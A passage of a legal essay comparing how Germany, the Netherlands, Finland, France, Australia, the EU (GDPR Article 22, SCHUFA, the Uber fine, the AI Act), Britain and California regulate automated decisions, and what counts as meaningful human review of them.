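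These provisions do not always distinguish bound decisions from discretionary ones. Section 495A covers anything the minister "may, or must" do under the relevant migration law. OPC now advises more caution and says agencies should consult the Attorney-General's Department before they automate a decision that needs discretion or judgment, such as whether a person "has made reasonable efforts". Deciding whether a taxpayer had a reasonable excuse is much the same task. Parliamentary committees will also ask whether the system could fetter a discretion.

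### Statutes that limit what a program may decide

Other legislatures limit the kind of decision a program may take alone. Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to issue a binding individual decision entirely by automatic means if a legal provision permits it and there is, in translation, "neither discretion nor a margin of assessment". An authority has a margin of assessment where the courts leave it some freedom to judge whether a vague legal term fits the facts. The section therefore excludes some bound decisions as well as discretionary ones.

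Section 24 of the same Act requires an authority that uses automatic systems to take account of significant facts that a person supplies and the automatic procedure would miss, such as a note about an emergency stay in hospital. Tax assessments come under a separate German code with a looser condition, which allows full automation as long as there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case.

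Article 40 of the Dutch act that implements the GDPR lifts the EU's restriction on solely automated decisions where the decision is necessary for a legal duty or a task in the public interest and is made "other than on the basis of profiling". The authority must also take suitable measures to protect the people affected. The Dutch government explained that human involvement adds nothing when an authority has little or no room for choice, as in awarding child benefit. The article covers more than that explanation suggests, because it excludes decisions based on profiling but does not expressly exclude decisions that involve discretion.

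Finland's Administrative Procedure Act, as amended in 2023, lets an authority decide a matter automatically if it has judged in advance that nothing in the matter requires "case-by-case consideration", or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. The program must follow rules that people wrote beforehand, and someone who does not get what they asked for must generally be able to have an official review the decision for free. If Finland had the British penalty, an official could judge whether appendicitis was a reasonable excuse and leave the rest to the program.

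In France the limit comes from the Constitutional Council, which reviews whether statutes comply with the constitution. In June 2018 it considered a law that let public authorities base some individual decisions solely on an algorithm. Senators had objected that self-learning algorithms would in effect take over the authorities' power to make rules. The Council upheld the law, reasoning that the algorithm would apply rules and criteria the authority had defined in advance. However, the authority must understand the system well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the system handled their case. An authority therefore may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise the rules it applies without the authority's "control and validation". The law also required authorities to tell people that an algorithm had been used, and to reconsider contested decisions without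 relying solely on one.

The German and French limits would sometimes lead to opposite results. Suppose a ministry has discretion over small grants and awards them by a published points formula. In Germany, Section 35a would not let a program make the awards, because the law leaves the ministry a choice. The French ruling would be less of an obstacle, since the ministry wrote the formula and can explain it. A model trained on past files to identify which illnesses usually count as reasonable excuses would probably face legal obstacles in both countries.

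The £100 date check, by contrast, would raise little difficulty under any of these laws, provided the necessary legal authority was in place. Where the law fixes the outcome, all these countries allow a program to do the clerk's job, and several treat the two nearly alike. Brennan and colleagues explain why with the example of a benefit that goes to everyone listed as a citizen in a particular database. Entitlement depends on the same entry whether a person or a program looks up the name.

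Some differences remain even here. The German program needs a specific legal basis, the French authority must disclose its use of a program, and the Finnish applicant can generally have an official review the decision. These extra duties seem to make up for nobody having looked at the individual case, and they do not depend on a program being worse than a clerk at comparing dates.

### Australia's planned framework

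Australia has been considering a general law since July 2023, when a royal commission on Robodebt, an unlawful automated scheme for recovering welfare debts, recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government services. The Attorney-General's Department consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025 (*Automated Decision-Making Reform*, 2024). In July 2026, Pollock (*Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*, 2026) reported that the government had put the Attorney-General in charge of developing the framework, which was still at the planning stage.

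Parliament has continued to authorise automation one scheme at a time. A bill introduced in 2026 to reform the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for disability support, would have let programs take actions that involved "a discretion being exercised" or "a state of mind" being formed. The majority in *Pintarich* had found that nobody at the tax office did this, and the bill would have authorised software to do it. Brennan and colleagues knew of no earlier Australian law that expressly automated discretion. They recommended leaving such judgments to people unless automating them clearly benefited the person affected.

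Parliament passed the bill on 19 August, according to the NDIS website (2026). The Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) describes the bill as allowing the scheme to automate decisions, subject to "protections and requirements".

On 7 September the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill of her own, arguing that Parliament should stop dealing with "one broken system at a time". Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) would make agencies disclose where they use automation and give people a fast right to review. For high-risk decisions, it would also require human oversight and a power to override the system. According to a machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), an entry on a site that tracks parliamentary business, the bill would also prevent the automation of discretionary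 judgments, with some exceptions. That would bring Australia closer to the German position. OPAX lists no stage after the bill's introduction.

A narrower duty takes effect first. From 10 December 2026, privacy policies in Australia must include key details about automated decision-making, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the information regulator checked the websites of 23 federal agencies authorised to use automated decision-making and found that only four disclosed that they did.

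## Article 22 of the GDPR and decisions made by fixed rules

Dutch law exempts child benefit and similar decisions from Article 22 of the GDPR, which binds companies as well as public authorities. The article does not mention programs that apply fixed rules, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers them. If it does, an organisation needs one of three specific justifications to have a program apply a rule, but needs none of them to have a clerk apply the same rule.

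### The wording

Article 22(1) gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions. It covers a decision "based solely on automated processing, including profiling", if the decision has legal effects for the person or affects them to a similarly significant degree. Britain kept the article when it left the EU but has since replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of its own law.

The leading interpretation of Article 22 is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. The CJEU, the EU's highest court, held that Article 22(1) applies only if three conditions are met: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal effect on the person or affect them to a similar degree.

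Although Article 22(1) is worded as a "right", the CJEU read it as "a prohibition in principle", which an organisation can break even if nobody complains. The prohibition does not apply if the solely automated decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented.

An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. When a law authorises the decision, Article 22 leaves the safeguards to that law, but the CJEU held that those safeguards must include the same three rights. People can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

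Suppose a tax authority in the EU used an automated date check to charge a late-filing penalty like the British one. The penalty has a legal effect, and nobody looks at the return. If the check counts as a decision, the authority needs a law that authorises the check and lets the taxpayer explain her hospital stay to a member of staff. Article 22 doesn't require such a law if a clerk compares the dates.

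Oddly, Article 22(4) makes it legally harder to automate the exception for this taxpayer than the penalty. It restricts automated decisions based on especially sensitive data, including health data, by requiring suitable safeguards and either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A program that ignores the line about the hospital does not trigger this restriction, but one that reads the line and cancels the penalty does, because it uses health data.

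### From personality profiles to any automated decision

The idea behind Article 22 comes from the French data protection law of 1978, which restricted how decisions that involved assessing human behaviour could be made. Courts could not base such a decision on automated processing that gave a profile of the person or their personality. Officials and private bodies could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for a decision.

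The EU adopted a version of this rule in Article 15 of its 1995 Data Protection Directive. The article covered significant decisions based solely on automated processing "intended to evaluate certain personal aspects", such as performance at work, creditworthiness, reliability and conduct. In 1992, the European Commission explained that an earlier draft did not cover a cash machine refusing to pay out because the customer had exceeded a credit limit, since the machine had not built a profile of anyone. The £100 date check would have been outside the article for the same reason.

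The GDPR, which has applied since 2018, dropped the evaluation requirement from the article itself and added the words "including profiling". On an ordinary reading, profiling is therefore just one kind of automated processing, so Article 22 can cover a decision even if the software evaluated nobody.

The older idea survives in the GDPR's preamble, however. Recital 71 describes the right as one against a decision "evaluating personal aspects relating to him or her", and the CJEU repeated this language in the SCHUFA case when explaining the risks the article guards against. A lawyer defending the date check could therefore argue that the EU never meant the article to cover more than evaluation. But a recital cannot override the article it introduces, and Recital 71 also gives the example of automatically refusing an online credit application, which a lender could do with a single condition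 about income.

### Does an if-then rule decide anything?

European regulators adopted the wider reading early. In guidelines first issued in 2017, the Article 29 Working Party, which then brought together the EU's national privacy regulators, said that imposing a speeding fine purely on evidence from a speed camera was automated decision-making, though not necessarily profiling. It would become profiling if the authority tracked a person's driving over time and set the fine accordingly.

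A speed camera that triggers a fine is very similar to the £100 date check, since both compare one measurement with a limit. But the regulators used the camera to show how automated decisions differ from profiling, and they gave no argument for treating the comparison as a decision.

Kalev and Vranjanin, who both work in corporate privacy management, argue in *Automated decision-making or automated decision-execution?* that software applying a fixed rule is not making an automated decision under Article 22. Their example is a website that accepts only credit cards issued in the United States. The site automatically refuses a European card, but people at the company decided to refuse such cards long before, and the software only executes their decision. They point out that, on a rigid reading of Article 22, even an email service that rejects a wrong password would be making an automated decision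 with legal effects.

One proposed test for whether Article 22 applies is whether the software makes a decision or only executes one. Under this test, software whose logic is fully traceable and follows a flowchart is executing a decision, so Article 22 should not apply. If people set only a broad goal, such as assessing whether applicants are creditworthy, and the algorithm determines which data to use and how, the software is making a decision. The ICO takes a similar view in its draft guidance, using the example of a payment card.

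Hiring is a harder case because much more depends on the decision. Kalev and Vranjanin report that, in its activity report for 2019, the data protection authority of the German state of Saxony treated the automatic filtering and ranking of job applicants as automated decision-making even where the criteria were set in advance. They warn against applying this view by default. If a manager has advertised that applicants need three years' experience and a degree, they argue, a tool that removes everyone else does only what the human resources staff would have done. By contrast, they say, software that rates applicants or analyses their body language and tone of voice is undoubtedly covered.

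This argument is attractive because it treats the program and the clerk alike. A human resources clerk who rejects everyone with less than three years' experience also carries out the manager's decision, and nobody thinks the applicant has a right to a different kind of clerk. The argument also fits Turing's human computer.

But applying a flowchart can involve hidden decisions that no one has made. An applicant may have worked two years full-time and two years part-time, and the manager's rule does not settle whether that amounts to three years. A clerk could ask the manager, but with software the answer depends on how it counts. If a supplier wrote the counting method, a person did make the choice, but that person was not the manager, who may not know about it. If a learned model extracts the years of experience from the CV, perhaps nobody made the choice.

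Kalev and Vranjanin ask who is responsible when a person has entered wrong data and the error is so obvious that any reasonable human would have corrected it. They find no clear-cut answer, but they insist that a company remains accountable for software that merely executes decisions. Even so, if Article 22 does not apply, a rejected applicant loses the specific rights to reach a human and contest the result, which are the rights most useful to someone whose data contains an obvious mistake.

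The password example is less of a problem for the wider reading than it looks. A user who mistypes a password can usually try again, so the refusal has no legal or similarly significant effect on them. The third condition therefore excludes most trivial automation without a special definition of a decision. It would not exclude a £100 penalty and might not exclude the rejection of a job application.

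The Dutch exemption also counts against the view that a program applying fixed rules makes no decision under Article 22. The Dutch parliament would have had little reason to exempt decisions such as child benefit awards if the article had never applied to them. It evidently believed that such a program could be making a decision, though one country's parliament cannot settle the meaning of EU law.

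Article 22 as now worded is better read as covering a simple if-then rule when the rule's effect is significant enough. Kalev and Vranjanin's argument is stronger as a criticism of the law than as an interpretation of it, because it shows how little the law depends on what a human would have added.

### The fine on Uber

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), fined Uber €824,990,000 over software that blocked drivers, the largest penalty so far under Article 22. According to the European Data Protection Board's online summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022. The AP handled it because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands.

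The AP objected to two triggers for deactivating Uber drivers' accounts. The first was suspected fraud, for which Uber's systems deactivated an account temporarily. Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reports that this included cases in which the systems concluded that a driver had taken unnecessary detours to raise the fare or had accepted trips without intending to complete them. The second was low customer ratings, which led to temporary deactivation and, if they persisted, permanent deactivation.

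The AP's reasoning follows the three conditions closely. The French regulator, CNIL, explains in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the AP classed the deactivations as automated decisions because of "the complete absence of human intervention". The deactivations affected drivers significantly because drivers with blocked accounts can no longer take rides or earn money through Uber. The AP also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automation. Stanciuc's *Uber fined 825 million euros over automated suspensions* (2026) quotes the decision as finding a breach of the drivers' "right to be informed".

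Monique Verdier, the AP's deputy chair, said that "a computer should not make decisions on its own that have major consequences". She added that a human being should have looked at these decisions first.

Uber called the fine disproportionate and said that its policies include human reviews and let drivers dispute suspensions. It said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and became permanent only after human review, and it denied ever having automated a permanent deactivation. The company told Reuters that it had deactivated 126 drivers in Europe because of low ratings in 2021. The fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, against a maximum of 4%, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. Judges in Amsterdam had ruled on automated decisions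 about Uber and Ola drivers in 2023.

Uber might have argued, as Kalev and Vranjanin do, that the software executed a choice made by people. According to PPC Land, the software acted when a driver crossed a threshold. If so, people at Uber had presumably chosen the rating at which a driver would lose access. Nothing in the regulators' public explanations suggests that this argument would have helped. The regulators ask whether a person took part in deactivating the driver, and someone who set the threshold months earlier did not.

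The case is still a poor test of the £100 date check, because a regulator could fine Uber without deciding how to treat software that doesn't evaluate anyone. A driver's average rating sums up what passengers thought of the driver's work, so even the 1995 Directive might have covered it as an evaluation of performance. The fraud flags go further, because they involve inferring from a detour that the driver intended to inflate the fare.

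### Credit scores and the place of the decision

Uber ran both the software and the accounts. In consumer credit, one company often calculates a score and another uses it, so a court has to find out which of them makes the decision.

In the SCHUFA case, a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she believed was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms. It refused to reveal which factors it had used and how it had weighted them, because it considered these trade secrets. It also said the lenders who bought its scores made the actual decisions.

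SCHUFA scores a person by placing them in a group of people with similar characteristics and predicting that they will behave as the group did. The CJEU held that calculating this score can itself be a "decision" if the lender "draws strongly" on the result. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The score therefore significantly affected the applicant, even though another company sent the refusal.

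The CJEU was trying to ensure that an applicant refused credit almost entirely because of a score could have it explained. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not explain it either, because it generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

SCHUFA argued that the decision is made by the lender who later acts on the score, while Kavel and Vranjanin attribute it to the manager who wrote the rule beforehand; both locate it in a person rather than the software. The CJEU rejected SCHUFA's argument and did not have to consider the other. It also left open whether Article 22 covered the lender's own act, so it never said whether a rule such as "refuse every applicant with a score below 90" would be a decision on its own. However, it described "decision" as a broad concept and warned that a narrow reading would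 let companies get around the article. Both points favour reading Article 22 broadly enough to cover fixed rules.

The CJEU returned to the subject in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment found her credit insufficient. The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims its method is a trade secret must show the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

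A fixed-rule program meets this standard easily. The tax authority could tell the taxpayer that her return arrived on 9 February, and that there would have been no penalty if it had arrived by 31 January. That is a complete account of the program. She would know that only the date mattered, though this may not satisfy her, since she wants to know why nobody took account of the appendicitis.

Janal (2026), in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*, found that German civil courts had mostly kept their old position on credit scoring and defended it with new arguments. One of these arguments is that the score did not decide anything in the particular case. In a June 2025 ruling, published as *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025), the appeal court in Nuremberg held that a score is not a decision if the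 company receiving it treats it as just one criterion. The mere possibility that the score had some influence was not enough to make it one.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on 21 October 2026 in four cases brought by people who wanted SCHUFA to explain their scores. SCHUFA won its appeals, and the cases return to the appeal court in Dresden, which must examine each score individually. But Rijo (2026) reports in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* that the reasoning favoured the company less than the result did. Where a score really determined whether a bank or shop would deal with someone, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against each other. It cannot refuse simply by calling the method a business secret. The judges also named six appeal courts that had demanded too much proof from consumers.

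They doubted, however, whether the right to an explanation covers the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves, because the right is tied to a decision and no lender acts on that score. In her commentary *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("transparency only when it hurts"), Hubrig (2026) warns against dismissing the rulings as outdated just because SCHUFA is already replacing its old scoring model. She thinks they set a dangerous course.

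Regulators and other courts have applied the article more readily. According to PPC Land, an Austrian decision in September 2025 found automated credit scoring indicators unlawful, and a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA in November 2025 to explain individual calculations. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automatic credit checks on people before visiting the site.

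The rights of someone refused credit now depend largely on how the lender used their score. The more mechanically a clerk at the bank applied it, the more likely the law is to treat the machine as having decided. If the clerk rejected everyone below a cut-off, the score was probably a decision and SCHUFA must explain it. If the clerk weighed the score against other facts, the score may not have been a decision, and the applicant may have no right to know how SCHUFA reached it.

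### The proposed rewriting of Article 22

The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The draft replaces the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions with a provision that a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only in listed circumstances. EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, strongly opposes the change. It argues that weakening or restructuring the article would make automated decisions seem normal in sensitive areas such as employment, credit and public administration.

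The change of form matters less than it appears to, at least in court. The CJEU already reads Article 22 as a ban with exceptions, and a rule that allows something "only where" certain conditions hold still bans it in all other cases. EDRi's concern is stronger if it is about how organisations will understand the article, because a text that begins with what they may do gives a different impression from one that begins with a person's right.

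The proposal would change the substance of the exception for contracts. At present, a company must show that a solely automated decision is necessary for the contract. The 2017 guidelines interpret this strictly, so a company that could achieve the same result by less intrusive means would struggle to show that automation is necessary. Under the proposal, the decision need only be necessary for the contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". A lender could then automate its refusals even if it had clerks who could do the work.

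PPC Land suggests that the case against Uber would have looked different under this text. That is plausible for the finding on Article 22, because Uber could have argued that its contracts with drivers required some way of deactivating accounts, whether a person or a machine did it. Uber would still have had to show that blocking a driver over low ratings was necessary for the contract. This argument does not address the separate finding that Uber told drivers too little.

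The proposal does not settle the dispute about decision and execution. The new version would still apply to a "decision" based on "automated processing, including profiling", so Kalev and Vranjanin could make the same argument about it. The Commission did not add an exclusion for software that follows preset rules.

The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that they kept the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow, and added safeguards on the use of sensitive data to train AI models. White also covers their position on cookies and the reporting of security incidents, but does not mention Article 22. Negotiations can start once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, and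 the present wording remains in force in the meantime.

### The line in the AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, does exclude software that only follows rules written by people. Its recital 12 distinguishes AI systems by their capability to infer. Kalev and Vranjanin would in effect apply a similar test to Article 22.

The AI Act weakens the argument that Article 22 excludes decisions made by fixed rules. It shows that EU legislators can exclude human-written rules explicitly, and Article 22 contains no such exclusion. The GDPR is eight years older, so legislators may not have considered the question, but the two laws also have different purposes. The AI Act regulates a kind of technology, so it needs a definition that leaves out ordinary software. Article 22 protects people from a kind of treatment, and a person who loses an income is harmed just as much whether the decision came from a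 one-line rule or a neural network.

The AI Act also does not cleanly separate written rules from learned ones. Recital 12 counts some systems that reason from knowledge encoded by people as AI, provided that they infer something from it. An elaborate program for assessing benefit claims might therefore qualify even if experts wrote all its rules, while a short flowchart would not.

On the regulators' reading of Article 22, the date check for the £100 charge would need a law to authorise it even if it falls outside the AI Act. If the authority replaced the check with a language model that read what the taxpayer wrote about the hospital and decided whether to cancel the charge, Article 22 and the AI Act could both apply, as could the restriction on health data.

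## How much a person must do for a decision to count as theirs

A tax authority that wants to avoid Article 22 can have a clerk approve each penalty that the automated date check produces. The article covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it doesn't cover a penalty the clerk has properly considered, but it probably does cover one he approves with a single click without opening the return. Long before such software reached the courts, judges had to consider how much the person signing must do, because ministers and lawyers also sign what other people have prepared.

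### Seven hundred pages in 43 minutes

*Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017), a Federal Court of Australia case, concerned visa decisions made without a machine. Mr Taulahi had come to Australia from Tonga aged 12, and Mr Carrascalao from East Timor aged seven. Both had long criminal records, and the immigration minister had cancelled their visas after linking them to motorcycle gangs. At 4:15 pm on 14 December 2016, the court set the cancellations aside and ordered the men's immediate release from detention. The minister cancelled the visas again at 8:18 pm and 8:25 pm, while the men were still in detention.

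Officials had emailed the papers to the minister's office at about 7:40 pm, roughly 330 pages on Taulahi and 370 on Carrascalao. The judges allowed five minutes for printing each batch and calculated that the minister had at most 43 minutes to consider both cases. His department had also drafted his reasons, nine pages for one man and ten for the other. It wrote repeatedly that he had "considered" or "had regard to" some matter, and he signed the drafts unaltered.

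The minister accepted that he had to give "proper, genuine and realistic consideration" to the merits of each case. The phrase comes from a 1987 judgment that also told officials who follow a policy to be ready to depart from it. In *Carrascalao*, the judges took the phrase to require an "active intellectual process" and found that 43 minutes was not long enough for that process. They set both decisions aside without saying whether the men deserved their visas.

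This minister had reached a conclusion, whereas nobody had in *Pintarich*, the case of the Australian tax letter. The judges accepted that he may have believed he had considered everything, but they held that his belief did not settle the matter.

The judges treated the time the minister spent as evidence, but set no minimum number of minutes per page. They also weighed the consequences for the men's families, the fact that neither man had a right to be heard first, and the minister's failure to give evidence about what he had done. They said that a court should not make such a finding lightly and that applicants must prove it. A minister may rely on his staff's summaries of the facts, although summarising an argument can take away some of its force. Carrascalao lost on a narrower complaint, that the minister had paid only lip service to his solicitor's letter. The letter and its attachments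 were short and the department had summarised them, so the judges would not infer that the minister had ignored them.

A clerk needs only seconds to compare 9 February with 31 January, and an active intellectual process seems unlikely to add anything. If he must also decide whether appendicitis was a reasonable excuse, he has to read what the taxpayer wrote, and a record that he spent three seconds on the file would be evidence that he did not.

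### The Kansas City stockyards

American courts impose a similar duty but make a breach much harder to prove. In 1933 the Secretary of Agriculture set the maximum rates that agencies could charge for selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. His order recorded "careful consideration of the entire record", but the agencies alleged that he had neither heard nor read any of the evidence and knew about the case only from talking to his staff. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Morgan v. United States* (1936) held that the order's statement was not conclusive, because otherwise an official could meet the statute's requirements "by mere assertion". The agencies were therefore entitled to try to prove their allegations. The Court said that "the one who decides must hear", a line later courts often quote. If an assistant had considered the evidence and the Secretary had not, the order was invalid.

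It turned out that the Secretary had read parts of the record and conferred with his subordinates. In 1938 the U.S. Supreme Court struck the order down because the agencies had not had a fair hearing, but it said that courts should not probe the Secretary's mental processes.

The Secretary then reopened the case and fixed rates at the same level for 1933 to 1937, with more than half a million dollars at stake. At the next trial, the agencies' lawyers questioned him at length about how he had studied the record, which ran to 1,340 printed pages and thousands more of exhibits. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Morgan* (1941), Justice Frankfurter wrote that the Secretary "should never have been subjected to this examination". Nobody may question a judge in this way, and Frankfurter thought that officials who decide cases deserve the same respect.

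The two *Morgan* rules are in tension, since an official must consider the evidence but the person affected generally cannot ask whether he did. The Australian judges relied on emails and text messages, and they held the minister's silence against him. Office software could provide similar evidence in America by recording when a clerk opened a file and when he clicked "approve", so nobody would need to ask him what he was thinking. But the 1941 ruling also objected to questions about the "manner and extent" of the Secretary's study. A software log would show the same things about a clerk's study, so an agency might try to keep the log out of court.

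### Four seconds on a lawsuit

A third line of cases concerns private law firms. American law forbids debt collectors from falsely implying that a message comes from a lawyer. Courts developed this ban into a requirement of "meaningful attorney involvement", which means that a lawyer who signs a collection letter must actually have reviewed the case.

Pressler & Pressler, a debt-collection law firm, sued Daniel Bock in New Jersey. Burr & Forman's *Third Circuit Remands Meaningful Attorney Review FDCPA Decision* (2016) reports that the lawyer who approved the complaint testified that he had spent "a total of four seconds" on it. In 2014, a federal district court ruled that the standard for letters also applied to court complaints and that the firm had broken it. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB files supplemental amicus brief in Third Circuit FDCPA case* (2016) reports that two federal agencies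 argued on appeal that the standard should apply to complaints.

In July 2016 the appeal court sent the case back without deciding the point, asking for a ruling on whether Bock had suffered a harm concrete enough to let him sue. In *Bock v. Pressler & Pressler, LLP* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey found that he had and restored the original judgment. The extension to complaints therefore rested on a trial court's opinion.

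This doctrine protects the meaning of a signature. Someone who receives a complaint signed by a lawyer may assume that a lawyer thinks the claim is sound, and may pay or settle for that reason. The assumption matters even if the debt is real. The concern is weaker for a penalty notice that names no officer, because such a notice does not suggest that anyone has looked at the tax return.

### Reviewers at Uber and in Austrian job centres

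When a person reviews software's output, a court must ask what the reviewer added. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on drivers whom Uber had locked out for suspected fraud. Uber said that specialists in its risk team had reviewed the cases. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court did not, because Uber had not shown that the specialists played more than a symbolic part or what qualifications they had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before blocking them. In a companion case, the same court treated automatic deductions from the earnings of drivers for Ola, another ride-hailing company, as decisions by software.

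The Austrian litigation concerned a program that predicted jobseekers' chances of finding work and sorted them into three groups, which affected the support they were likely to get. The employment service told its counsellors that the final choice was theirs. The data protection authority banned the system in 2020, partly because it feared that counsellors would routinely adopt the result. A federal court lifted the ban later that year, reasoning that the counsellors did make the final decision. In December 2023, two weeks after SCHUFA, the Supreme Administrative Court overturned that judgment. After that ruling, the counsellors' formal power to disagree no longer kept the score outside Article 22 if the score largely determined what they did.

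The Dutch judges looked for evidence of the reviewers' work and found too little, while the Austrian judges considered how closely the outcome followed the score. Following the score too closely could be a problem even if well-trained counsellors read every file.

### Britain's definition

Under Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Parliament put the same words into the separate rules for police and other law enforcement bodies, which appear in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018). Articles 22A to 22D took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply retroactively, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

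The new articles no longer ban most solely automated decisions. An organisation may make such decisions if it gives the person information about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Article 22D also lets ministers specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

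The statute does not define "meaningful". In its draft guidance, the ICO says that the reviewer should assess the decision while it can still change, consider the data behind it, and have "discretion and authority" to alter it. The reviewer should also have enough training to understand the system's logic and limitations. This review has to happen for every decision, because spot checks leave the unchecked cases with no reviewer. Typing in the data does not count as meaningful involvement. An HR manager meets the standard if she reviews the clocking-in records before warning an employee about lateness. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on the draft in May, and its *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations apply the concept inconsistently.

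The draft's word "discretion" is hard to apply to bound decisions, where the law leaves the clerk no choice, such as charging £100 for a return that was late without excuse. Read literally, the draft would mean that nobody can be meaningfully involved in a bound decision that starts with software, however carefully they check it. A more sensible reading is that the clerk must be able to correct the facts and stop a penalty that the rule does not support. He would meet that test if he could open the return, read about the hospital stay and apply the exception, but not if he saw only two dates and a button, however long he looked at them.

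The British test also determines whether people have any of the new rights. If nobody looks at the taxpayer's file, she can demand that a person intervene, provided the regulator accepts that the date check counts as a decision. If a clerk reviews the file properly but overlooks the hospital, the taxpayer has no such right under these articles and must use the ordinary tax appeal.

### California's corroboration rule

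A California law enacted on 30 September 2026 forbids employers from 1 July 2027 to "rely solely" on an automated decision system when firing or disciplining workers (GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026). An employer that relies on one "primarily" must have a person corroborate the output. If the reviewer cannot corroborate it, or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. The employer must also tell the worker in writing that it relied primarily on a system and that a person reviewed the decision.

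This goes further than the British draft in specifying what happens when the reviewer disagrees. A manager cannot just note the reviewer's doubts and then fire the worker based on the score.

The law is much less demanding about how the reviewer works. It doesn't mention training or set a minimum time. It lists personnel files, peer reviews and witness interviews as possible sources, but it also allows "data that was collected or used to produce the ADS output". Suppose a system flags a warehouse worker for long idle periods because her scanner was broken. A reviewer who checks the scanner log will find the same idle periods and can corroborate the output without learning about the fault. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, an earlier version of the bill required the reviewer to "conduct an independent investigation", but the law the governor signed doesn't include those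 words.

The law covers systems derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence if they assist or replace "human discretionary decisionmaking". It excludes calculators and databases. A program that counts late arrivals and issues a warning at the third may therefore fall outside the law, especially if company policy leaves the manager no choice. The law would then not stop an employer from firing people under a fixed rule with no reviewer.

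### What each test looks at

The tests overlap less than their similar wording suggests.

| Test | Time | Information | Authority | Competence | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Carrascalao* | Strong evidence | The papers, or accurate summaries | The minister alone | Not examined | Staff may draft and summarise |
| *Morgan* cases | Closed to questioning | The evidence and arguments | The official who decides | Not examined | May confer with staff |
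| *Bock* | Four seconds too short | The case file | The lawyer who signs | A qualified lawyer | A lawyer's own review |
| Amsterdam ruling on Uber | Not central | Contact with the driver | More than symbolic | Qualifications | A real contribution |
| Austrian ruling | Not central | Not central | Not enough by itself | Not central | How far the score settles the result |
| ICO draft | Before the decision takes effect | The relevant data and factors | Power to alter the result | Training in the system | Actual impact on the outcome |
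| SB 947 | None set | The system's data or other evidence | Failure to corroborate blocks use | None set | Not required |

The legal tests require competence mainly when a machine is involved. The Australian judges never asked whether the minister understood immigration law, because Parliament had given him the power and voters could judge how well he used it. A person reviewing software's decisions must also understand how the system goes wrong. That takes a minute to learn for a date check, but even an experienced fraud investigator may not know when to distrust a fraud model's score.

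People who decide with help are not all held to the same standard of independence. The minister could sign his department's draft if he had thought about it, and the Secretary of Agriculture could take advice. No court expected either of them to redo the work alone. It would be odd to demand complete independence from a clerk who reviews a program, since he would have to do the whole job by hand and the program would serve no purpose. He needs some way to find out that the program is wrong, which in the warehouse example means information that did not come from the scanner.

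### A duty to ask about the machine

All these tests examine the person. A different approach, open only against public authorities, asks whether they had good reason to trust what they relied on. Samiul Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, finds this duty in a British case about schools. (He is not Aziz Huq, the critic of a right to a human decision.)

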